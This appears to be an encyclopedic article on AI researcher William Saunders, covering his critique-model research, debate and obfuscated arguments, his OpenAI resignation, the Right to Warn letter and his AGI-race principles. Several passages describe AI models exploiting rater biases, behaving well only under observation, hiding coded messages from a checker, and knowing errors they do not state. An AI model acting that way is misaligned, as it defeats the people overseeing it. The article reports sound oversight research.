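# William Saunders: his alignment research at OpenAI, his resignation and his public warnings

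## Saunders's career and his reasons for leaving OpenAI

William Saunders is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 until he resigned in February 2024. His field is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other researchers know him mainly for training language models to point out flaws in written answers. In the summer of 2024, he drew wider public attention when he signed an open letter on the right of AI company staff to warn of risks and told an interviewer that he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". That September, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

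Saunders's warnings concern systems more capable than the chatbots of 2024. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saunders (2024) uses the same definition in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explained in a 2023 description of OpenAI's plans that an AGI does well across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which a system is far more capable than people.

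### Training on human approval

Developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant partly by rewarding it for answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers then adjust the first model, over many rounds, to produce more answers that the second scores highly. Saunders worked on an early system of this kind and co-authored the paper about it, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021). The model searched the web before it answered and was trained on contractors' demonstrations and comparisons.

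The weak point is that the reward measures approval. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one will reward both, and if the plausible one reads better, training will favour it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws that exploit human biases. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. A harder problem is that a more capable system might recognise when people are checking its work and behave well only then, and it would earn the same rewards as a system that always behaved well. Scalable oversight is researchers' name for the general problem of giving AI systems correct feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge.

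Years earlier, Saunders had seen how much human work it took to oversee much simpler programs. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues studied how a program could learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous error. Saunders or Sastry watched every frame for four and a half hours while a learning program played a slowed-down Atari game, and blocked each move that would have led to an outcome they had defined as a catastrophe. They then trained a second program, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions and take over.

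The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangerous situations were more varied, it cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. A comparison program that received heavy penalties for catastrophes but was never blocked never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the program forgot over time how to avoid catastrophes and had to cause more of them to relearn it.

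Two of the difficulties in that paper resemble the ones Saunders later worked on at OpenAI. The method required too much human attention, since some other Atari games would have needed years of watching. The Road Runner Blocker also failed, because the program it was overseeing found situations that the Blocker misjudged. In both cases the problem lay in the oversight, but these were toy games with catastrophes chosen to be easy to avert at the last moment, so the results provide little direct evidence about language models.

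### From Waterloo to METR

Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo. He gave the University of Oxford as his affiliation on the 2017 paper. Before OpenAI, he worked as a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people and machines could check. He also wrote as William_S on LessWrong, an online forum much used by alignment researchers. Two of his early posts, *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* and *HCH is not just Mechanical Turk*, discuss the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to supervise strong AI systems by giving a human judge help from weaker ones. A later post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* (William_S, 2023), suggested training models to emit a hidden marker before each refusal, so that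 developers could directly measure how likely a model was to refuse.

Saunders joined OpenAI's Alignment team in 2021. In his Alignment Forum profile, he divides his three years there into roughly three jobs. He first worked on critiques, the subject of the 2022 paper. He then developed an idea from his colleague Nick Cammarata into a method for using one language model to write explanations of what individual parts of another respond to. After that, he managed four people who studied how those parts work together to process a given text. Their work led to Transformer Debugger, a tool OpenAI released as open source.

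In a comment on the same forum, Saunders discussed an obvious gap in the explanation method. Researchers test an explanation by giving it to another model, which uses it to predict how the part being explained will react. A deceptive model could write explanations containing a code that only the predicting model understands. Saunders proposed training the predictor to read explanations as a person would, so that it ignored any code. He conceded that a deliberate attack on the predictor might still succeed. He added that if researchers ever caught an explaining model hiding messages, they should stop and find out why, since that might be enough evidence of deception.

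After OpenAI he joined METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An earlier version of his staff page, METR's *William Saunders*, listed him as a member of technical staff. The current version lists him under former staff as "no longer affiliated", with no leaving date. No later employer appears in the public record. His LessWrong profile, William_S, lists some later activity, including MindfulBlocker, a Firefox add-on that grew out of his wish for a blocker that makes users justify visiting a distracting website to a language model before it opens the site.

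### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, and the Alignment team became part of it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the group. They aimed to keep people in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. They planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources and hoped to succeed within four years, according to Fortune (2024).

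The pledge mattered because safety experiments on large models need the same scarce chips that train and run commercial products. But it covered only existing computing power, and a fifth of what OpenAI owned in mid-2023 would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more.

The team apparently never received even that much. Leike wrote on X in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing several people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI has published no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown, but Leike's public remark is consistent with their account.

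Sutskever and Leike resigned that May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) quotes Leike's parting complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some of the remaining researchers moved to teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to advise on all its projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Goldman in August that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. That is one former employee's count, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

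Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, at most seven months of them under the Superalignment name. Many press accounts wrongly give him three years on the Superalignment team, which existed for only ten months. He also left before the team's leaders did, although in May 2024, three months after his resignation, Fortune reproduced a post that counted him among those who had gone "over the last week or so". The team still existed when he left, so its dissolution cannot have been his reason for leaving.

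### The interviews

Saunders first explained his decisions at length on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. The episode, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), appeared on 7 June, days after the open letter. It covered what he had seen at OpenAI that made him leave and sign the letter. On 3 July, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz released the interview that made Saunders widely known.

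In it he said he used to ask himself at OpenAI whether the company was on a path more like the Apollo programme or more like the Titanic. Apollo stood for an organisation that expects things to go wrong. His example was Apollo 13, the 1970 flight on which an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. Tangermann quotes him in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* as saying that the programme had enough "redundancy" to adapt and bring everyone home. The Titanic stood for the opposite, because people called it unsinkable yet it did not carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board. Saunders accused OpenAI of putting "newer, shinier products" first, as he thought the ship's owner, the White Star Line, had done.

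Saunders was most unsettled by the mismatch between OpenAI's ambition and its behavior. He told Kantrowitz that the company wanted to change the world, but that when it released things "their priorities are more like a product company". Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left after claiming it felt like the 'Titanic'* describes the disaster he had in mind as a large-scale cyberattack or help in making a biological weapon. The lifeboats in his Titanic comparison would include delaying the launch of new language models so that researchers had time to assess the harm the models might do.

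In August he gave a plainer reason to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic. Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that Saunders left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would honour its safety commitments. By then Marcus had spoken to three people who had left since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. All three told him of broken promises, but only Saunders agreed to be named.

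### How well the comparison holds

Business Insider pointed out to Saunders that Apollo had safety failures of its own. The worst was a fire in January 1967 that killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. Saunders replied by email that no one can develop AGI, or any new technology, with zero risk, and that he wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps" against the risks. The fire arguably helps his case, because NASA then flew no crew for some 21 months while it redesigned the capsule. But it also narrows his claim, because Apollo was safe in the sense that NASA learned from a disaster, and that is possible only when the disaster is small enough to survive.

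His lifeboat analogy is less apt. Lifeboats are used after a collision, whereas a delay for testing comes before release and is closer to an inspection in port. A nearer equivalent in AI would be a way to limit the damage after a model fails in use, such as withdrawing it quickly, which is harder if anyone has already copied the model. Apollo 13 is the better comparison here, because its crew survived by moving into the lunar lander, a separate craft with its own oxygen and power.

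The Titanic carried more lifeboats than British law required, but the law had not kept up with the size of ships. On that reading, the lesson is more about who oversees a company than about the company's character. Saunders raised a similar concern in his talk with Marcus, where he worried that the head of an AI company could legally release a dangerous model over the objections of its lawyers and engineers, and perhaps its board.

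The phrase "all possible reasonable steps" also gives no way to tell when the steps are enough. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Saunders doubted that any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) for advanced AI would ever be as reliable as the calculations done before the first nuclear test in 1945, which showed that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Companies would therefore also weigh the expected benefits of a release, and he wanted them to base that judgment on careful argument about reduced risk rather than on "CEO vibes". This standard is more modest than the Apollo comparison suggests.

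OpenAI rejected the general charge. In August 2024, a spokesperson responded to the reported departures by telling Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. OpenAI had already argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, that a gradual series of releases is safer than a long silence followed by one very powerful system, because it gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to adapt and lets the company learn from real use while the stakes are still low.

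Saunders and OpenAI differ mainly over whether early failures will be small. If they are, each release works like a test flight, and shipping products early is part of the safety programme. The argument weakens if a model can behave well under observation and badly elsewhere, or if its first serious failure is the kind of attack Saunders described to Kantrowitz. Good results from earlier models would then be weak evidence of how the next will behave. Releasing in steps also helps only if the company is willing to stop when a step goes badly, and Saunders had lost faith that OpenAI would.

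Others thought the alarm was premature. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in the week of the open letter, called the safety argument "a bit tedious" at a time when the harms of language models had been more funny than terrifying. Goldman reports a stronger objection from the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who said that AGI was still decades away and that fear of it would produce laws that stifled useful work. Saunders partly agreed. He told Marcus that current AI was not all that scary and that nobody knew when dangerous AI would come, though he thought it at least somewhat plausible that AGI would arrive within a few years. Marcus did not, but he agreed with Saunders that companies and governments had to settle who controls decisions about AI before the next large advance, whenever it came.

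## The 2022 paper on models that criticise their own answers

In 2022 Saunders and his equal first authors, Catherine Yeh and Jeff Wu, worked with four OpenAI colleagues to test a possible remedy for the weakness of training on human approval. They assumed that checking a critique is easier than judging a whole answer. Someone reading a long program may miss a bug, but can usually confirm it quickly if a colleague points to the faulty line and explains the fault. A model that pointed out flaws might therefore help people judge an AI system's answers when they could no longer do so unaided.

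This method requires less skill from people than older training methods do. Training a model by imitation requires someone who can do the task. Training it on ratings requires a rater who can find the flaws in a bad answer. With a critic's help, the rater only has to recognise a flaw that the critic has described. If the critiques become too hard to check, another model could criticise them, and so on. Researchers call this layered scheme recursive reward modelling. Saunders and his colleagues tested only the first layer, by asking whether critiques help people find flaws.

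### Training one model to answer and to criticise

The task was topic-based summarisation, in which the writer summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Contractors called labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions asking for such summaries, drawing on about 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

The researchers trained a language model in rounds. It first learned to imitate summaries written by labelers. It then wrote its own summaries, and labelers judged whether each one contained a flaw, described any flaws they found, and rewrote the summary to remove them. After retraining on this material, the model also wrote critiques, which labelers marked as helpful or not. The final model learned all of these tasks from human examples, without reinforcement learning, so it was never rewarded for critiques that people merely found persuasive.

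One of their examples is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. It ends with the narrator thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". The question asks for the setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The example then runs through the other jobs:

- **Judging:** yes, the answer contains a flaw.
- **Criticising:** the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.
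- **Judging the critique:** yes, it is helpful.
- **Refining:** the new answer places the kingdom "in the video game Minecraft".

A reader who had skimmed the story could easily accept the first answer, yet needs only its last line to confirm the critique.

### The assistance experiment

To test whether such critiques help people, the researchers asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. The model wrote some of the summaries, labelers wrote others honestly, and labelers wrote the rest to mislead, with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers reviewed each kind either with or without help, which made six conditions, and a different person took each condition for a given question. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's critiques and its estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

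Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, and took roughly the same time. With the critiques, they found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often a missing detail, though labelers also found more major and critical ones.

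These counts could mislead, because a person who sees eight plausible critiques may simply accept some of them, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The misleading summaries provide a better test, since their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labelers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% with help. The writers also judged whether the other critiques of their summaries were valid. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the valid share hardly changed, from 73% to 71%, so the labelers were not just accepting bad critiques.

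A less favourable result appears in an appendix. The team had first tried to help people choose the better of two answers, which is the judgment used in training on human approval. Critiques written by humans improved those choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be chance. The researchers dropped that experiment because it needed much more labelling to show an effect. Their main result is therefore about finding flaws, and doesn't show how much the model's critiques would have improved the training signal.

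### Larger models and better summaries

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of differing ability. Labelers found flaws less often in summaries written by the larger, more capable models, and the flaws that remained were harder to criticise. Even so, these models more often produced a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, because they had improved more at criticism than at writing answers that were hard to fault.

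That is encouraging for oversight, since the danger is that answers become more convincing while the checks on them don't improve. But the pattern was less consistent on the simpler artificial tasks the team also tried. The researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a fundamental trend and did not know whether it would persist under reinforcement learning.

They also tested whether a model could use its critiques to improve its own summaries. Large models could, but small ones gained almost nothing. The best results came when the model wrote several critiques and worked from the one it rated most helpful. But this takes extra computation, which the model could use in other ways. When it wrote eight direct rewrites without critiques and kept the one it judged least likely to be flawed, the results were about as good and possibly better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that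 putting a flaw into words helps the model itself, though a written critique still has the advantage that a person can check it.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic is of limited use if it can tell that an answer is bad but cannot explain why. To measure this, the researchers put three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers each ability yields:

- **Generator (G):** the model writes one answer.
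- **Discriminator (D):** the model writes N answers and keeps the one it scores as least likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides how serious each criticised flaw really is, and the answer with the least serious one is kept.

One of their measures is how often the chosen answer beats the generator's single answer. The generator scores 50% by definition. For the other two, the team mostly used N = 2 candidate answers, and a perfect judge would score 75%. Half the time, the second answer is better and the judge wins by picking it. Otherwise the judge keeps the original, and the tie counts as half a win, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the original is one of N candidates, it is the best with probability 1/N, so the ceiling is (1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N, or 1 − 1/(2N). Against a fresh third answer, a perfect judge choosing from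 two would win only two thirds of the time.

The discriminator-critique gap is a model's score as a discriminator (D) minus its score through its critiques (C). A model that scored 65% as a discriminator and 60% through its critiques would have a gap of five points. For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same as models became more capable.

Because the same model judges answers and writes critiques, a positive gap suggests that its yes-or-no judgment contains information that its critiques leave out. If clumsy writing were the only cause, the gap would likely narrow in larger models, which write better. It did not, and the researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words.

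They also raised another possible reading, that a discriminator might recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary is poor without locating any flaw. The model would then have no specific flaw to report. People can similarly tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how.

Results were mixed on the artificial tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques without labelers. The gap was positive on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but negative on adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap means that the critiques were better than the model's own judgment at picking out good answers. The researchers suspected that their scoring caused this, because C lets a reliable checker throw out false critiques. The model can guess at a flaw and have the checker verify it, while D involves no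 checker. A gap of zero therefore does not prove that a model states everything it detects.

### The paper's limitations

The researchers acknowledged that they had little certainty about what counts as a good summary or a good critique. Labelers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, which was no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. This is some evidence against the premise that critiques are easier to judge than answers, since one would then expect more agreement about critiques. A misleading critique of a good answer may also look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

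The task was also easy. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes to do it unaided, so help could make little difference, and the result may not carry over to work that people struggle to evaluate. Some questions may also have no simpler part to check. The researchers gave the example of how to solve climate change, where a critique might depend on economic predictions that are just as hard to assess. On matters of taste, people may disagree about whether something is a flaw.

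The team also noted that critiques cannot expose a problem the model is unable to put into words, and thought this might be a core difficulty of alignment. This limitation matters for the more dangerous systems Saunders later warned about.

### Obfuscated arguments

Saunders had already met a version of this difficulty while working on debate, another proposal for scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that a debater defending a false answer would lose, because its opponent could show the judge the weak step in its argument.

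In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in 2020 with people as debaters and judges. They credited Saunders with building the web interface and other substantial help, and the 2022 paper's reference list names him as a co-author of *Debate update*. The trials exposed what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, where a dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion without either side knowing which step is wrong.

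Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only tell the judge that each step has about a 1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the false step nine times out of ten. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because true conclusions often need them, and a dishonest opponent can make the same vague complaint about a sound argument.

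Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two secret primes. A mathematical test can show that such a number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to spot it. They were more worried by the physics questions in their trials because, as far as they could tell, a debater could answer every one with a false argument that looked like an honest one.

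Writing out the whole argument and checking each step would solve the problem only for short arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version a human can follow is far too long to produce. Debate was meant to avoid this by exploring a single path through the argument, but obfuscated arguments exploit that restriction to one path. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since described a theoretical answer called prover-estimator debate.

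A critic faces the same obstacle. Even an honest one could report only that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is false, and could not point to a faulty step for a person to check. This limitation gives some technical support to Saunders's later statement to senators that nobody knows how to control AGI.

### From summaries to code review

OpenAI later applied the critique method to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) named the 2022 paper as the closest predecessor of their critic, CriticGPT. They built CriticGPT on GPT-4 and used reinforcement learning, which the earlier team had not. For more reliable ground truth, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record the bugs they had added. The people rating critiques then knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

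On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real bugs.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did so in 6% of cases. The comparison may overstate CriticGPT's benefit, since it had selected which answers to flag. McAleese and colleagues also did not train models on the corrected ratings to test whether they improved, because that would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

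By December 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every proposed change to OpenAI's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The team chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. That is sensible for everyday work, but a safety check may need to catch more bugs even if it raises more false alarms. For checks used during training, the team preferred to catch as many errors as possible.

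As in the 2022 paper, the same underlying model writes and reviews. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to evade its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this. They found the reviewer about as effective on AI-written code as on human code, although its performance on AI-written code fell faster when it had less computing time. But on a different task, reasoning about sound recordings, *AudioProcessBench (2026)* found that even some of the strongest critics were worse at catching errors in their own reasoning than in that of other models.

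### When help becomes a hindrance

People can also rely too heavily on a critic. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences. An AI checker working alone was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, and the checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

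The team then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations improved their judgments when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict led people to repeat its mistakes. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with quotations alone. However, once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

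This applies to the 2022 experiment, which showed people the model's critiques and its own estimate of how helpful they were. The results on planted flaws suggest that this display helped there, but it might do harm on a harder task or with more skilled raters. A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority (2026)* hints at a related effect. Four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers' scores had ranged from 3 to 8.

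### Errors that models detect and do not report

Researchers have since looked inside models for signs of errors that the models do not report. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their probe scored 0.95 on one small model and between 0.72 and 0.85 on four others. Yet when the model with the best score was wrong, its average stated confidence was still 4.55 out of 5, against 4.87 when it was right. Asking the models to try again made them slightly less accurate, so the internal signal did not help them correct their errors.

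Such findings resemble the discriminator-critique gap, but they are easy to overinterpret. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that probes could detect corrupted information in a chain of arithmetic almost perfectly but could not usefully predict whether the final answer would be right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of which called for "no". A probe could separate the two halves, but so could the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". The model's threshold for saying "no" was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

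That explanation does not account for the 2022 result. Saunders and colleagues already used the model's probabilities for their discriminator and compared answers to the same question, so a misplaced threshold would not have affected the result.

Other models correct errors without mentioning them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of several models. On school-level problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the mistake remained uncorrected in their reasoning. They recovered from their own mistakes at a rate of at most 1.9%. Planted errors may therefore make a model look better at catching its own mistakes than it is.

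Saunders and colleagues had left reinforcement learning for later work. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to admit a failed answer is unstable under this kind of training. In one number puzzle, a model finished with an expression that gave the wrong total and neither admitted failure nor claimed success.

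## The Right to Warn letter and what he asks of AI companies

Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He dropped that plan because of the agreement he received on leaving, which "broke my trust completely", he wrote in his August 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*.

### The exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, usually called equity, that entitled them to a share of its future profits. When employees left, the company asked them to sign a general release of legal claims. The release also contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days lost all their units, including vested units, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees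 from the sales that were their only chance to turn units into cash, so even those who signed had reason to stay on good terms with the company. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, aysja (2024) dated such agreements to at least 2017.

In early May 2024, Saunders announced his resignation on LessWrong. When a reader asked why he was posting now, he replied, "No comment." Others were already guessing that such answers meant there was a secret agreement. Later that month, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement's terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk.

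Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Within days the company dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from theirs, unless the promise was mutual. Saunders acknowledged these changes but noted that they came only after exposure and heavy pressure from inside and outside the company.

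Saunders was mainly concerned about safety. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised the chief executive on whether a model was safe enough to release. Saunders pointed out that the company could have fired a member who objected, then threatened their equity to stop them from discussing the dispute with the public or the government. He did not claim that this had happened, but the possibility explains why he took an employment contract as evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous technology.

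### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Saunders, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had worked with Saunders on WebGPT. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

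The Right to Warn letter argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that specially designed boards and charters were not enough to change this. It said the companies knew far more than outsiders about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, it argued, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employer.

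Ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this, because it focuses on illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet regulated. An engineer who thought a new model could help someone make a biological weapon might have no offence to report. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by hindering vested pay. That wording would rule out shutting critics out of sales as well as cancelling their units.
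2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The anonymity must be verifiable, so that staff do not have to take the company's word for it.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
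4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

### Publishing confidential information

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They say staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try it first. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public. A company that wants to protect its secrets therefore has a reason to set up the process soon.

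One objection is that nobody can take back a published secret. Details of how a company trains its models would help competitors, and a description of a dangerous ability or a security hole might help an attacker. The third principle makes an explicit exception for trade secrets, but the fourth only rules out unnecessary disclosure. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that the policy would leave such disclosures to the judgment of individual employees. He also warned that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if they feared a colleague might later publish what was said. Safety staff would then know less about coming releases, which is the opposite of what the signatories wanted.

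A good process would reduce both dangers, but the signatories did not define when a process is adequate or has failed. If a board investigates a concern and disagrees with it, the employee may think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked. The second principle would at least involve an outside body, which might settle such disputes if it could examine the evidence.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for its staff. The hotline met only part of the second demand, which also covers regulators and independent experts.

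### Principles for the AGI race

In his essay, Saunders also discussed how companies should make dangerous decisions. He imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, then watches the United States drop it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He hoped he would have resigned like Joseph Rotblat, who left when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Or he might have signed Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb.

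Plausible arguments about consequences had supported both building the atomic bomb and using it. Saunders concluded that people should not rely only on such arguments when their information may be wrong or the people around them may have biased their thinking. He looked for rules that would limit the damage if the person following them were mistaken. His eight principles are meant to keep people from taking gambles that could end in disaster and from racing to build a risky technology when there is a better way.

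The first principle is to seek the broadest legitimate authority possible for a decision. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept the project secret from most of Congress, and Saunders thinks such secrecy needs an extremely strong justification. At a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. He distrusts even well-meaning insiders, because those who have worked hard to make a system safe struggle to think critically about how it might still go wrong.

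Second, Saunders holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He would not accept benefits only 1.1 times the harms. He might accept ten times, if the people making the estimate were confident that it was not off by a factor of ten. That confidence is hard to justify for rare disasters. If a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 100, the expected harm is a hundred times greater than it thought, which more than erases the tenfold margin.

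Saunders also ranked the evidence a company might offer. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI because no one can specify the risks mathematically. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by testing, ranks above tests that merely fail to bring out dangerous behaviour, and "vibes" rank last. He considers it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, since no one then knows how many similar problems remain.

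He again used the calculation about the atmosphere before the first nuclear test as his example of good evidence, describing it as beyond reasonable doubt. He thought that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would probably have been too high. According to a correction that follows the essay, the calculation left more doubt than he had described, and Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking it until the day of the test.

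The next four principles are about races. In Saunders's sense, a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world, on the grounds that this helps it win and that its victory would be better than a rival's. His advice to such a company is as follows:

- It should have an exit strategy, with written conditions for stopping. An AI company could then work on products and reliability instead of more capable models.
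- It should keep accurate information about its rivals. One that has caught up by copying may be unable to overtake, and claims about China should rest on facts such as actual data-centre construction.
- It should weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing.
- It should seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation, attracting the other side's scientists, or competing on safety.

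Saunders said he feared an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he was more afraid that both sides would escalate and cut corners on safety. He listed sabotage as an alternative to racing, but only by a government and only against a party behaving recklessly.

The seventh principle is to avoid giving power to people or structures that cannot be held accountable. Szilárd and Einstein had helped start the bomb project by writing to President Roosevelt, but they had no control over how the government used the bomb. Szilárd's petition never reached Truman. The last principle is to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles, for example because your superiors are hiding important information from you. Saunders thinks the safest default in that case is to leave.

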